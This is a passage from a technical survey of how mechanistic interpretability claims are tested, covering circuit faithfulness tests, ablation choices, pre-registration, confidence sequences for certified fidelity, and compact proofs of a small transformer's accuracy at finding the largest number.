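The other two tests set a lower standard, but a circuit passes only if there is evidence that it meets that standard. In the sufficiency test, the null hypothesis is that the circuit has less than a 90% chance of being more faithful than a random circuit. Shi and colleagues build each random circuit by adding random paths from input to output until it reaches a chosen number of edges. They draw 100 random circuits, and the candidate passes if it is more faithful than at least 96 of them. With fewer than 29 random circuits, the candidate would fail even if it were more faithful than all of them, so a small sample counts against the producer here.

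The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% the size of the whole model. The docstring and induction circuits beat random circuits 30% of its size. A random circuit can lack edges that the task needs even at 90%, so that result is less impressive than it sounds. If a random circuit included each edge independently with 90% probability, it would contain all of a 50-edge circuit only about 0.5% of the time. The researchers therefore also estimated how often a random circuit contains the candidate circuit. If the candidate is the mechanism, a random circuit should match its faithfulness only about that often. Induction came closer to this ideal than docstring did.

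The partial necessity test compares the damage from removing the candidate circuit with the damage from removing a random circuit of the same size. Removing each of the four trained circuits did significantly more damage than removing random edges from outside it. When the random edges could come from anywhere in the model, the docstring circuit no longer passed.

Shi and colleagues then removed larger and larger random circuits. For IOI and greater-than, replacing the activations on every edge in the model reduced faithfulness less than replacing only those on the circuit's edges. This happened when the replacements came from matching prompts, but not with zero ablation. The researchers concluded that the drop in faithfulness from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

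### The ablation is part of the claim

These results hold only for one choice of ablation. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same ablation method. The studies differed in whether they replaced nodes, edges or whole paths, where the replacement values came from, and whether they replaced values at every token or only at certain positions.

Some combinations of these choices pushed the IOI circuit's score below 0%, which means that the circuit ranks the wrong name above the correct one. Ablating at every token position consistently lowered the score, while averaging the replacement values over more sentences raised it. The circuit also scored higher when the sentence began with the subject than when it began with the indirect object.

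Some individual sentences had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. This can happen because the score is the circuit's gap between the names divided by the full model's gap. If the full model's gap is only 0.01 and the circuit's is 3, the circuit scores 30,000%. A few sentences like this can dominate an average of the percentages, but they have little effect when the circuit's average gap is divided by the full model's average gap.

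Miller and colleagues argue that some of these choices have a right answer. If a claim is about edges, the test should ablate edges, and if it specifies token positions, the test should respect them. Other choices, such as what replaces an ablated activation, depend on what the researcher wants to explain. If the replacement is an average over sentences with the same grammar, the network still has the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to determine which name. If the replacement is zero, the circuit also has to determine that a name is needed.

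The choice of ablation also affects the search for circuits. An earlier study of Tracr models tested three automated search methods against circuits that were correct under zero ablation, although the methods used or approximated resampling. None fully recovered those circuits. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on edges and tested all three against the circuits that are correct under resampling. All three methods then recovered the circuits perfectly.

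### What later benchmarks found

One response to these problems is to fix the choices for everyone, as *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) does. It pairs every test input with a fixed counterfactual input that supplies the replacement values. It also has a private test set, so that a producer can't tune a circuit to the test. For IOI, this set contains names and objects that don't appear in the public data. The main score measures how far a method's circuits are from matching the full model, averaged over many circuit sizes, so zero is best.

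Edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much each edge matters, scored 0.03 on IOI in GPT-2 with counterfactual values and 0.29 with averages. Random circuits scored 0.75. But the benchmark always tests with counterfactual values, so the version that also used them to search had an advantage.

This advantage disappeared on a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known IOI circuit, which let them check whether a method ranked the circuit's edges above the others. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the version with averages scored 0.78 and the version with counterfactual values scored 0.73. Measuring each edge's effect exactly instead of estimating it gave the best faithfulness score on GPT-2, 0.02, but scored only 0.28 on the known circuit, which is below chance. They ran this slower method on fewer examples, which may explain part of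 the result. Still, a method's faithfulness score on one model did not reliably predict whether it would find the right edges in another.

Comparisons between circuits can be just as fragile. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, extracted circuits from a transformer that predicts steps in simple logic proofs and from a version of it with 75% of its weights set to zero. The two circuits had few groups of connections in common, sometimes hardly more than expected by chance. They seemed to share many of their top ten attention heads, but this overlap fell sharply when ties between equally scored heads were broken at random instead of by a fixed rule.

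Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the more faithful of two equal-sized circuits is also the better one. They took published circuits, including those for IOI, greater-than and docstring, and made variants by swapping some components for others. The faithfulness score compared each variant's output probabilities with the full model's. They counted a variant as better if it did better on separate prompts, which usually meant giving the same answer as the full model more often. With resampling, the worse variant scored higher in 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs, depending on the task. For greater-than, using zero ablation instead raised this rate from 4.4% to 53.4%. Among circuits that four automated search methods found in pretrained language models, the rate with resampling was 13.2% to 24.4%.

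The gap between ablation methods arises partly because Geng and colleagues always used resampling to decide which circuit was better. For variants of the published circuits, half of the errors under resampling involved a difference of one percentage point or less, but 333 of the 2,879 errors involved at least five points.

They suspected that the replacement values disturb the components that remain in the circuit, and affect some circuits more than others. To test this, they took 100 pairs that the score had ranked wrongly and restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits. In 96 of the pairs, at least one restoration reversed the ranking. They tried up to 50 restorations per pair, which made a success easier to find, but a restoration counted only if it also worked on new prompts.

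Their measurements also show that a circuit's results on the ideal tests are a poor guide to how often it gives the same answer as the full model. Under resampling, the IOI circuit matched the full model's answer 99% of the time, even though it had failed all three tests. The docstring circuit, which the earlier study had listed as minimal, matched it only 34% of the time.

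## Thresholds fixed in advance and confidence bounds that allow repeated looking

Shi and colleagues chose a significance level before running their tests, but a researcher who does this can still try several ablation methods and report the most favourable result, or add inputs until a circuit passes. In 2026, interpretability researchers tried remedies for both problems. Pre-registration, writing down the measurements, thresholds and predictions before seeing the data, makes it harder to change a claim afterwards. A confidence sequence stays valid however often researchers check the results, so they can safely stop adding inputs at any time.

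### Four bars for a small transformer

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) set four numerical thresholds before analysing a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters. The transformer takes a string with three types of bracket and outputs the current symbol, the nesting depth, and whether the string has been valid so far. The explanation assigns roles to the parts of the network, such as counting depth or matching a closing bracket to its opener. The threshold for behaviour uses KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ.

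| Bar | Measure | Threshold | Original network | Four other networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | KL divergence between the outputs of explanation and network | Below 0.0001 | 0.000174 | 0.000024 to 0.000190 |
| Weights | Largest mean squared difference after alignment | Below 0.001 | 0 | 0.26 to 0.30 |
| Patching | Correlation of predicted and measured effects of replacing an activation | Above 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.52 to 0.69 |
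| Ablation | Correlation of predicted and measured losses after an ablation | Above 0.99 | 0.9997 | 0.52 to 0.69 |

On the original network, the explanation missed the behaviour bar by a factor of 1.74. McCann reported a near miss instead of loosening the bar, and traced most of the gap to the depth output, where the network spreads probability over neighbouring depths. The bar catches real faults, since the score became almost 1,000 times worse when McCann deliberately merged neighbouring depths in the output weights.

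McCann concedes that the other three passes are not evidence about the mechanism. The explanation is the trained network itself with labels added, so its weights match by construction. For the patching and ablation bars, McCann had planned to predict each component's effect from the slope of the loss at the current activation, a shortcut called attribution patching. That test failed, with correlations between predicted and measured effects ranging from −0.63 to 0.59 across five trained networks. McCann then switched to integrated gradients, which add up the slope along the path from the replacement value to the original one. That sum equals the measured effect by a mathematical identity, so the correlation has to be close to 1 and the new test could not fail.

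McCann kept the threshold at 0.99 but changed the quantity it applied to. McCann describes a change to the training method as the project's only departure from the plan, but also reports changing the predictor, replacing a hand-written specification with the trained weights, and using 10 million samples instead of 100 million. Because McCann disclosed these changes, a reader can discount the three passes, which a checker who compared only the thresholds with the plan would have counted.

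To test whether the explanation applied to other networks, McCann trained four more with the same fixed input and output weights. McCann then aligned each with the original by reordering heads, rotating coordinates and making other changes that don't affect behaviour. Three of the four passed the behaviour threshold, but all four failed the other thresholds. (The patching and ablation thresholds apply to the same measurement here, so failing both counts as one failure.) The explanation of the original network therefore didn't predict what an ablation would do in another network that behaved almost identically.

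To account for this, McCann proposed that independently trained networks do the same computation in rotated coordinates. The evidence comes from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features, which McCann trained on one network and applied to a second. It reconstructed the second network's activations worse than a constant guess would, but after a single rotation of those activations, it did almost as well as on the first network. The same correction restored most of the reconstruction across nine versions of Pythia-70m, a small public language model. The idea may well be right, but it is an exploratory finding even though the study was pre-registered, because McCann formed it after the bars had failed and none of the four bars measures it.

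### Predictions frozen in version control

Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, registered individual predictions instead of general thresholds. They study rules that a small language model learns and then loses within one training run. Given "Sue cried because", their 11.5-million-parameter model should continue with "she". It scored 0.94 on such prompts after 925 training steps but close to zero by step 3,500, although the training text still contained the same evidence for the rule. They argue that the model keeps a rule if the text supports it often enough, and otherwise replaces it with a more common pattern, here a general preference for "he".

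Before reading the relevant data, the researchers committed every metric, threshold and predicted direction to version control, software that records each change to a file. Later changes had to be dated amendments, and they labelled any analysis they thought of afterwards as a later addition. They also fixed in advance the conditions under which they would not score a prediction. For example, they weakened the rule by changing "she" to "he" in some of the training text, and had agreed to void the result if the edit damaged unrelated skills. One of the three doses damaged those skills in two of three training runs, so they voided its result, although it would otherwise have counted as a correct prediction.

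Of the 42 predictions, 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 were unscoreable, so about 65% of the scoreable ones were right. Li and Sreedhar had also registered seven falsifiers, results that would count against a whole line of argument, and two of them occurred. In the first, a single borderline run contradicted a claim about every run. In the second, they tried to bring the lost rule back by adding supporting sentences at up to three times the density that sustains the rule in another set of training texts, and no run recovered.

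This record lets a reader compare the paper's main claim with the evidence. Li and Sreedhar write in their abstract that one statistic, how often the training text shows the rule winning, predicts which rules survive. But both registered predictions that ranked rules by this kind of statistic failed. Their frozen counting program had found no girls' names in the web text because of how the model's vocabulary splits them. A simpler counter, adopted later, ranks the two collapsing rules lowest but has not yet been formally tested. The causal evidence is stronger in one direction. When they changed "an" to "a" before vowels in a growing share of cases, accuracy on that rule fell at every step, from 0.96 to 0, as they had predicted.

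A checker could repeat much of this, since the code is public and all the training took about 36 hours on one graphics processor. Li and Sreedhar also trained 18 more models, registered two predictions about them, and left them unexamined for a later blind replication. The weak point is the evidence of timing, because version control records the order of changes but lets whoever makes a change set its date. A sceptical checker would therefore want a copy of the plan lodged with someone else before the experiment.

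### Heads that pass three tests and fail a fourth

Fixing a threshold in advance helps only if the test matches the claim. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, separates four kinds of evidence that an attention head carries out an operation such as addition:

- Necessity: ablating the head damages the task more than it damages other tasks.
- Decodability: a simple classifier can tell from the head's activation which task or operation the prompt requires.
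- Reversibility: after an ablation, restoring the head's original activation in the same prompt repairs the damage.
- Transfer: moving the activation into a different prompt makes the model perform the operation from the first prompt.

Quirke tested heads in three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on prompts about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. In the Qwen model, ablating five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 for time questions and by at most 0.486 for other kinds. Restoring the leading head's activation on the prompt recovered 82% of the loss. Quirke then moved this activation from a prompt about adding times into one about subtracting them. This raised the log-probability of the first prompt's answer by 1.209, less than the 1.338 rise in a control where both prompts required the same operation. The activation therefore carried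 something general about the prompt, such as its format or the numbers in it, and nothing specific to addition.

The main results table lists nine heads or groups of heads. One matters mostly while the model is producing its answer. The other eight passed the first three tests but failed the transfer test.

These failures leave open whether some heads carry a portable operation. Quirke ran the full transfer test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and a separate check raised doubts about the test's sensitivity. A state that other researchers had found reusable raised Qwen's success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. In a purpose-trained toy network, a similar override worked in one of three versions, and the other two were inconclusive. Still, a researcher who had pre-registered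 only the first three tests would have reported eight clean passes, even though there was no evidence that any of these heads carries a portable operation.

### What a confidence bound is about

Pre-registration doesn't reveal how far a measured score might be from the true one. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, offers a statistical method for this, abbreviated CIF. The producer first has to state exactly which quantity the score estimates:

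θ = E[ Y(X, I) ], with X drawn from D and I drawn from Π.

Here X is an input drawn from a stated distribution D, I is an intervention drawn from a stated distribution Π, and Y is a score between 0 and 1. For interchange interventions, Y can be 1 when the network and the explanation give the same output after matching swaps, and 0 otherwise. The average of Y is then the explanation's fidelity, CIF's term for this kind of faithfulness.

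For a circuit, Asiaee runs the model on a corrupted prompt and copies in the circuit's activations from the clean prompt. The score is the share of the clean behaviour that this brings back:

Δ = (g_patched − g_corrupted) / (g_clean − g_corrupted),

where g is the gap between the logits of the two names in the IOI task. CIF needs bounded scores, so values below 0 count as 0 and values above 1 count as 1. This prevents the percentages in the tens of thousands that Miller and colleagues found for single sentences. It also hides any overshoot, because a circuit that separates the names three times as sharply as the full model gets the same perfect score as one that matches it.

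If the producer fixes the number of runs in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives the number needed to estimate θ to within ε, with at most a probability δ of a larger error:

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

With δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, this is 3.689/0.005, or 738 runs. Halving the margin of error to 0.025 takes four times as many.

### Why looking early breaks the guarantee

The 5% risk applies to a single look at the results, after a number of runs chosen beforehand. Researchers often look after 100 runs, then after 200, and stop when the score seems good enough. Each look is another chance to stop on a score that is high by luck. With ordinary 95% intervals based on the normal distribution, ten evenly spaced looks raise the chance that at least one interval misses the true value to about 19%. Hoeffding intervals are wider, so the risk takes longer to pass 5%, but it eventually does. Their width shrinks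 in proportion to 1/√n, and the random swings of a running average will sooner or later exceed any fixed multiple of 1/√n. A producer who could keep adding runs forever would almost certainly reach a point where the interval excludes the true value.

A confidence sequence avoids this by sharing the 5% among all possible looks. Asiaee's simplest version allows an error probability of

δ_n = 6δ / (π²n²)

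at the n-th run. These probabilities add up to exactly δ over all n, so the chance that any interval in the whole sequence misses θ is at most δ. The interval after n runs is the average score plus or minus √(ln(2/δ_n)/(2n)).

Confidence intervals that allow repeated looking are wider than those that allow only one look. After 738 runs the margin is 0.109 instead of 0.05, and reaching 0.05 takes about 4,200 runs. But the producer may stop as soon as the lower end of the interval reaches the value they want to certify, say 0.90. Unlike in Shi and colleagues' tests for an ideal circuit, a small sample doesn't help the producer.

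### Betting against a candidate value

Hoeffding intervals have the same width whether the scores are all close to 1 or scattered between 0 and 1. Asiaee therefore also uses a method based on betting. Imagine a gambler who wants to discredit the claim that the true average is m. The gambler starts with one unit of money, and each run multiplies it by

1 + λ(Y − m),

where λ is a stake that the gambler chooses before seeing the score Y. A positive stake wins money when the score is above m. If the true average really is m, the bets are fair, and a result called Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching 20 units to 1 in 20. Reaching 20 units therefore rules out m with at most a 5% risk of error, whenever it happens. The confidence sequence consists of all the values of m that the gambler hasn't ruled out.

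If m is 0.90 and every score is 1, each run multiplies the money by at most 1.05, because Asiaee caps the stake at 1/2. The money therefore needs at least 62 runs to pass 20. When Asiaee compared a network with an identical copy of itself, certifying a fidelity of 0.90 took 64 runs with betting and 889 with the Hoeffding sequence.

Asiaee tested whether these intervals contain the true value as often as they should by repeating one evaluation 500 times in each of several settings. In the harshest setting, the program checked the interval after every 10 runs and stopped as soon as the interval excluded a chosen value. The Hoeffding sequence contained the true value every time, which shows how conservative it is. The lowest coverage rate for the betting method was 93.0%, which an appendix shows came from a setting with a nominal level of 90%. Under the same repeated checking, its 95% intervals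 contained the true value 96.6% of the time and its 99% intervals 99.2%.

The guarantee covers one claim, chosen in advance. A producer who evaluates many circuits and reports the best one needs a Bonferroni correction, so for five circuits with a joint risk of 5%, each interval has to be valid at 99%. The guarantee also assumes that no run is discarded. Each restart after abandoning an unpromising sequence adds a new 5% chance of error, so a checker should either see all the runs or draw new ones.

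### Looking for failures without distorting the score

After seeing a few swaps fail, a researcher may want to try more swaps like them. A plain average would then make the explanation look worse than it is under Π. CIF corrects for this with importance weighting. It draws each intervention from Π with probability 1 − α and from a second distribution, which favours suspected failures, with probability α. It then multiplies each score by the intervention's probability under Π divided by its probability under this mixture.

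Suppose one type of swap makes up 1% of Π, the second distribution always picks this type, and α is 0.3. The mixture then picks it 30.7% of the time. Scores from this type get a weight of about 0.03 and all others get about 1.43, so the weighted average still estimates θ. No weight can exceed 1/(1 − α), which limits how much a single run can change the result. Only the choice of interventions can be shifted toward failures in this way, because the guarantee still requires the inputs to be random draws from D.

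The method is valid, but it didn't save runs in Asiaee's experiments. Adaptive sampling, which learns from earlier failures, took a median of 118 runs to show that one simplified network had a fidelity below 0.70, compared with 88 for ordinary random sampling. It took a median of 3,800 runs to certify another at 0.90, compared with 1,217 for random sampling. Asiaee concludes that adaptive sampling is more useful for finding failures than for certifying high fidelity, but each comparison was repeated only five times, so the evidence for even this conclusion is weak.

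### The same network at two swap rates

The first application was a classifier for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Asiaee used four methods to simplify its second hidden layer from 512 units to 64, 128 or 256, and tested how often each simplified version agreed with the original after swaps. Each test used two images and swapped each remaining unit between them with probability p. With 256 units, p = 0.5 swaps about 128 at once, and p = 0.1 swaps about 26.

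At p = 0.5, none of the twelve simplified networks could be certified at a fidelity of 0.90, and the highest fidelity estimate was 0.689. At least six were certified at 0.90 when p = 0.1, and the table shows three that kept 256 units.

| Method | Fidelity at p = 0.5 | Fidelity at p = 0.1 | Runs to certify 0.90 at p = 0.1 (betting) | Same (Hoeffding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the units that vary most | 0.689 | 0.990 | 64 | 1,141 |
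| Merge units with learned formulas | 0.559 | 0.984 | 93 | 1,219 |
| Keep units at random | 0.521 | 0.954 | 249 | 3,549 |

A producer could truthfully certify any of these networks at 0.90, and a checker who preferred p = 0.5 could correctly reply that the network often gives a different answer from the original. CIF requires the producer to state p, which shows why the two disagree but doesn't settle which p is right. At p = 0.1, even a random half of the units passes, so a score above 0.90 is weak evidence that the producer has found the units that matter.

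The choice of score matters too. At p = 0.5, one simplified network scored 0.674 when Asiaee counted matching answers and 0.578 when the score also accounted for the output probabilities. The two intervals didn't overlap. For milder swaps, the different scores gave similar results.

The fourth method, hard pruning, scored about 0.10 at every size, the same as guessing among ten digits. With 384 units kept, hard pruning scored 0.101, while keeping random units scored 0.988. This gap suggests that Asiaee applied hard pruning incorrectly. A narrow confidence interval can't reveal such a fault, because it shows only how precisely the score was measured.

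### Three heads or thirteen

Asiaee also evaluated five circuits of different sizes for the IOI task in GPT-2 small, with up to 2,000 runs each.

| Circuit | Estimated recovery | Runs to certify 0.90 (betting) | Runs to certify 0.90 (Hoeffding) | Runs to certify 0.95 (betting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 heads | 0.964 | 110 | More than 2,000 | 840 |
| 7 heads | 0.959 | 118 | More than 2,000 | 1,545 |
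| 9 heads | 0.970 | 104 | 1,973 | 413 |
| 11 heads | 0.971 | 104 | 1,954 | 369 |
| 13 heads | 0.972 | 102 | 1,875 | 357 |

With the betting sequence, certifying a recovery of 0.90 for the circuit with 13 heads took 102 runs, compared with 1,875 for the Hoeffding sequence. But the circuit with three heads needed only 110 runs, and all five circuits were also certified at 0.95, so a checker would learn very little from one of these certificates about which circuit to prefer.

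The test itself is probably the reason. The three heads are name movers, and copying their activations from the clean prompt supplies the right name, so the model doesn't need the earlier heads that determine which name to copy. The recovery score is therefore nearly insensitive to most of the mechanism that Wang and colleagues described, even though the bound on it is valid.

Asiaee recommends comparing two explanations by running both on the same inputs and interventions and computing an interval for the difference. In one MNIST comparison, between merging units and keeping random ones at p = 0.5, the estimated difference was 0.033. The betting interval had a margin of 0.016, small enough to tell the two apart, while the Hoeffding interval's margin of 0.067 was too large.

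### A precise score can fit several explanations

Asiaee acknowledges that CIF solves an estimation problem, how to work out a quantity from a limited sample, but leaves open an identification problem, whether that quantity would single out one explanation even if it were known exactly.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers regularly confuse the two. They audited ten papers that use causal language, including the original IOI study, and found none with a section on the assumptions needed to identify a cause. By their coding, five of the papers treat a good score as support for a causal claim without stating those assumptions, three do so in part, and the other two critique such scores. One assumption that usually goes unstated is that an intervention doesn't activate a normally dormant route through the network. If it does, the measured effect is real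 but doesn't show how the network works without the intervention.

In the audit, one person coded only ten papers, which the researchers had picked themselves. A follow-up with two coders and 30 papers also found no dedicated section on assumptions, but the coders read only abstracts and basic details such as the title, which were unlikely to reveal one. The complaint is also partly about whether papers label their assumptions as assumptions. Lin and Liu list the completeness of the circuit among the assumptions that the IOI study left unstated, but Wang and colleagues had defined completeness as a criterion and reported a search that found cases where the circuit failed it. Lin and Liu's proposal doesn't depend on the exact counts. They want researchers who make a causal claim to list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if that assumption were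 false.

An explanation can score perfectly and still be far from unique, which is clearest in networks small enough to search completely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on logical functions and enumerated the candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute XOR, such as checking that at least one input is true but not both, or checking separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

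Méloux and colleagues tried only two candidate algorithms on this network, and both matched it in several places with an interchange intervention accuracy of exactly 1. When they searched for circuits first, they found many that reproduced the network's output without error, and more than one consistent interpretation for a given circuit. They counted two explanations as incompatible if the algorithms differed, or if the same algorithm was located in different parts of the network.

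CIF could certify all of these perfect matches, and a larger sample would only narrow the intervals around a score of 1. Méloux and colleagues consider whether this matters. Any explanation that reliably predicts or controls the network is enough for someone who only wants to do that, but finding out which algorithm the network uses requires a stricter criterion than the ones these explanations passed.

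## Proving the accuracy of a small transformer that finds the largest number

A confidence interval around a faithfulness score describes an average under one rule for sampling inputs and interventions. Gross and colleagues wanted a guarantee that accounts for every possible input, and they used an explanation of the network to keep the proof short.

Their networks find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each number is one token, so on the list (12, 50, 7, 31) the network should give its highest logit to 50. Formal proofs about software take a lot of effort, so they picked a very simple task to find out whether one can reason about a network with less work than running it on every input. Lists of four numbers were the longest for which they could still run every input.

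The experiment used 151 transformers, each trained from a different random seed. Each has one layer, one attention head, no MLP layer, vectors with 32 entries, and 8,320 weights in total. During training, each transformer saw 384,000 random lists, less than 2.5% of the 16.8 million possible lists. Their average accuracy over all possible lists is 0.9992. Because this figure is exact, it can be used to measure how far the accuracy guaranteed by each shorter proof falls below the true accuracy.

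### A program and an argument

Each proof pairs a program, C, that computes a bound from a network's weights with a mathematical argument, Q, that the bound is valid. Q doesn't depend on the weights, so one argument covers all 151 networks. To certify a network, the producer runs C on its weights and supplies a record of the run. A checker who accepts Q can repeat the run. Gross and colleagues therefore measure the length of a proof by how much computation C takes. They count the arithmetic operations and work out how that number grows with the size of the vocabulary, the length of the list and the size of the vectors.

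Gross and colleagues wrote 102 versions of C, 100 of which are variations on one method. For the versions that need less computation, the paper only sketches the final steps of Q. Q also assumes exact real numbers, but computers run both C and the network in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds them. Gross and colleagues expect that existing methods can bound the rounding error, but they leave this to future work.

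### How the network finds the largest number

In a network with a single attention layer, the output splits exactly into separate contributions. The network gives its answer at the last position, so the head's query comes from the last number, t₄. The head divides its attention among the four positions in shares a₁ to a₄, which add up to 1. The logit for a possible answer j is then

a₁·copy(t₁, j) + a₂·copy(t₂, j) + a₃·copy(t₃, j) + a₄·copy(t₄, j) + direct(t₄, j),

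plus a small term for the positions. Here copy(t, j) is what full attention to the number t would add to the logit of j, and direct(t₄, j) is what the last number adds through the residual stream without going through the head. A third table, attend(t₄, t), holds the attention score of each number t. The softmax function turns the scores into shares by making each share proportional to the exponential of its score. Two smaller tables hold the effects of position on the attention and on the output, so five tables describe the whole network.

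The explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Measurements on all 151 networks support both halves:

- The attention score rises by an average of 1.236 for each step up in the attended number, almost regardless of the last number. A number therefore gets about e^1.236, or 3.44, times as much attention as the number one below it.
- In the copying table, the entry for the attended number itself is on average 21.7 higher than the entries for other answers. Copying is unreliable only for numbers up to about 6, which decides the answer only if all four numbers are that small. This happens in about 1 list in 7,000.
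- Position hardly matters. When Gross and colleagues set its effect on attention to zero, the average accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993.

These averages show which lists are hard. In an idealised network where every entry equals its average, the 11 in the list (11, 10, 10, 10) receives 3.44 times as much attention as each 10. It therefore gets 3.44/6.44, or 53%, of the attention, and the three 10s share the other 47%. The copying gap of 21.7 then gives the answer 11 a lead of (0.534 − 0.466) × 21.7, or about 1.5. Entries in the direct table have an average size of 2.5, so they could overturn this lead. With (14, 10, 10, 10), the 14 gets 98% of the attention and leads by almost 21, so the rest of the network is unlikely to change the answer.

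A proof has to allow for the worst combination of the small effects, so the lists it fails to verify are mostly those in which another number is just below the largest. The networks get nearly all of these lists right, but confirming this takes a detailed calculation.

### From 16.8 million lists to 179,000 cases

In the brute-force proof, Q is trivial because C outputs the accuracy itself. A shorter proof has to deal with many lists at once, and for this Gross and colleagues needed a result that keeps the largest number in the list. The simpler fact that a weighted average is never worse than its worst entry gives a bound of only 0%. Using it means assuming that all the attention goes to the most harmful number, and a head that ignores the largest number will get the answer wrong.

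In the list (50, 20, 35, 10), the largest number is 50 and the last is 10. Gross and colleagues prove that, leaving aside the small effects of position, any wrong answer's lead over the right one on this list lies between its leads on (50, 20, 20, 10) and (50, 35, 35, 10). If the network gets both of these simpler lists right, it must also get the original right. They call the simpler lists pure sequences, which contain at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The same argument works for longer lists, since one can keep replacing numbers until only one other number is left.

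C also avoids trying every order of the numbers. For the effect of position on the output, it uses whichever position does the most harm. For the effect on attention, Gross and colleagues prove that checking two extreme arrangements is enough. This is an example of pessimal ablation, which applies even if no real input would produce all of these worst values together. Zeroing the effect of position on attention had suggested that the effect doesn't matter, but zero is only one possible replacement. Assuming the worst value gives a guarantee but lowers the bound a little.

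This leaves about 179,000 cases, one for each combination of the largest number, the last number, the other number and how often it occurs. C computes the five tables once, then looks up the entries for each case.

To see how the cases add up to a bound, suppose the largest number is 50, the last is 10, and two of the first three places hold numbers below 50. C tries each number from 0 to 49 in both places. Say it confirms the right answer for every number except 48 and 49. It then counts a list as correct if both of its smaller numbers are 47 or less. The 50 can be in any of the first three places, so there are 3 × 50², or 7,500, such lists, and C counts 3 × 48², or 6,912, of them as correct. It counts the rest as wrong, although the network may well get most of them right.

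This is called the cubic proof because the number of operations it takes grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It certifies an average accuracy of 0.953 in about 2^25 operations, or 34 million. Gross and colleagues estimate that the brute-force proof takes 2^47 operations, about 4 million times as many. Their estimate seems high, because one pass through a network this small should take fewer than 100,000 operations, which puts the total closer to 2^40. Even then, the brute-force proof would take about 30,000 times as many operations as the cubic proof.

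### Never looping over three numbers at once

The cube of a 50,000-token vocabulary size is more than 10^14, so Gross and colleagues looked for sub-cubic proofs, which consider at most two numbers at a time. With less computation, C has to make more worst-case assumptions, and the explanation helps the researchers choose ones that weaken the bound only slightly.

They start from the fact that numbers well below the largest get very little attention, so C can treat them all alike. In one network they examined closely, full attention to a smaller number could favour a wrong answer by about 43. The smaller number's lower share of attention reduces this to about 13 if it is one below the largest, and to about 0.3 if it is four below. Full attention to the largest number usually gives the right answer a lead of at least 7. The details of a smaller number therefore matter when it is one below the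 largest, but not when it is four below.

The producer supplies a table of gaps, with an entry for each combination of the largest number, the last number and the count of smaller numbers. For a gap of g, C groups all the numbers at least g below the largest. It assumes that they all draw as much attention as the member that draws the most, and harm the output as much as the most harmful member, even if these are two different numbers. If the network would still give the right answer, C counts every list with that combination and at least that gap as correct. It counts lists with a closer runner-up as wrong. In the network studied, the gaps were typically between 1 and 5, and about 6.9% of lists were counted as wrong because their runner-up was too close.

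The gap table is a certificate in the same sense as the two factors of 8051. A simple search for the best gaps takes longer than the brute-force proof, though Gross and colleagues think the search would be easy to speed up. The checker only has to verify the gaps. Q holds for any gap table, so bad gaps can weaken the bound but can't make it false.

C also has to combine several tables with little computation. The direct table involves the last number and the answer, while copying the largest number involves the largest number and the answer, so checking every combination would mean looping over three numbers. C can loop over only two at a time if it first finds the worst last number for each answer and then adds the result to the copying term. However, the separate worst cases may be impossible to have in the same input.

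### The mean+diff trick

Gross and colleagues reduce this loss with what they call the "mean+diff trick". Suppose C must find the minimum of f(x, y) + g(y, z), but trying every combination of x, y and z would take too much computation. Let f be 0 when y = 0 and 10 when y = 1. Let g be 10 or 11 when y = 0, and 0 or 1 when y = 1, depending on z. The true minimum of the sum is 10.

Minimising f and g separately gives 0 + 0 = 0. This bound is valid but poor, because it uses y = 0 in f and y = 1 in g. The trick is to take the average of g over z, written ḡ(y), and move it across to f:

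min (f + g) ≥ min [f(x, y) + ḡ(y)] + min [g(y, z) − ḡ(y)].

In the example, ḡ is 10.5 when y = 0 and 0.5 when y = 1, so the first bracket is 10.5 either way. The second bracket is −0.5 or 0.5. The two minima add up to 10, which is the true minimum.

The inequality holds for any f and g, but the bound is tight only if g varies little with z. We therefore need to know which quantities vary little, and we can learn this from the explanation. Attention hardly depends on the last number, so averaging over that number loosens the bound only slightly. The sub-cubic proof certifies an average accuracy of 0.702 with the trick and 0.349 without it, using nearly the same amount of computation. Since the two versions differ in little else, this comparison is good evidence that knowing the mechanism improves the proof.

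### Replacing a table with two lists

The remaining savings come from not computing some tables in full. C has to multiply four matrices to get the 64 × 64 entries of the attention table. But if attention depends almost entirely on the attended number, a rank-one approximation should describe the table well. It uses two lists of 64 values, one for the last number and one for the attended number, and approximates each attention score by multiplying a value from one list by a value from the other.

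A singular value decomposition breaks a table into a sum of such products, ordered by size. In these networks, the first product was on average about 620 times as large as the second. The first product's list for the last number was nearly constant, and its list for the attended number rose steadily, as the explanation predicts. C can therefore use the approximation in place of the table if it also bounds the worst-case error. Some versions also do this for the direct table.

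The table below gives averages over the 151 networks. In the formulas for the amount of computation, v is the vocabulary size, k the list length and d the vector length. The quadratic proofs also use low-rank approximations, but they bound the error without multiplying any of the large matrices together.

| Proof | Cost grows as | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | v^(k+1)·k·d | 2^47 | 0.9992 |
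| Cubic | v³k² | 2^25 | 0.953 |
| Sub-cubic | v²k² + v²d | 2^21 | 0.702 |
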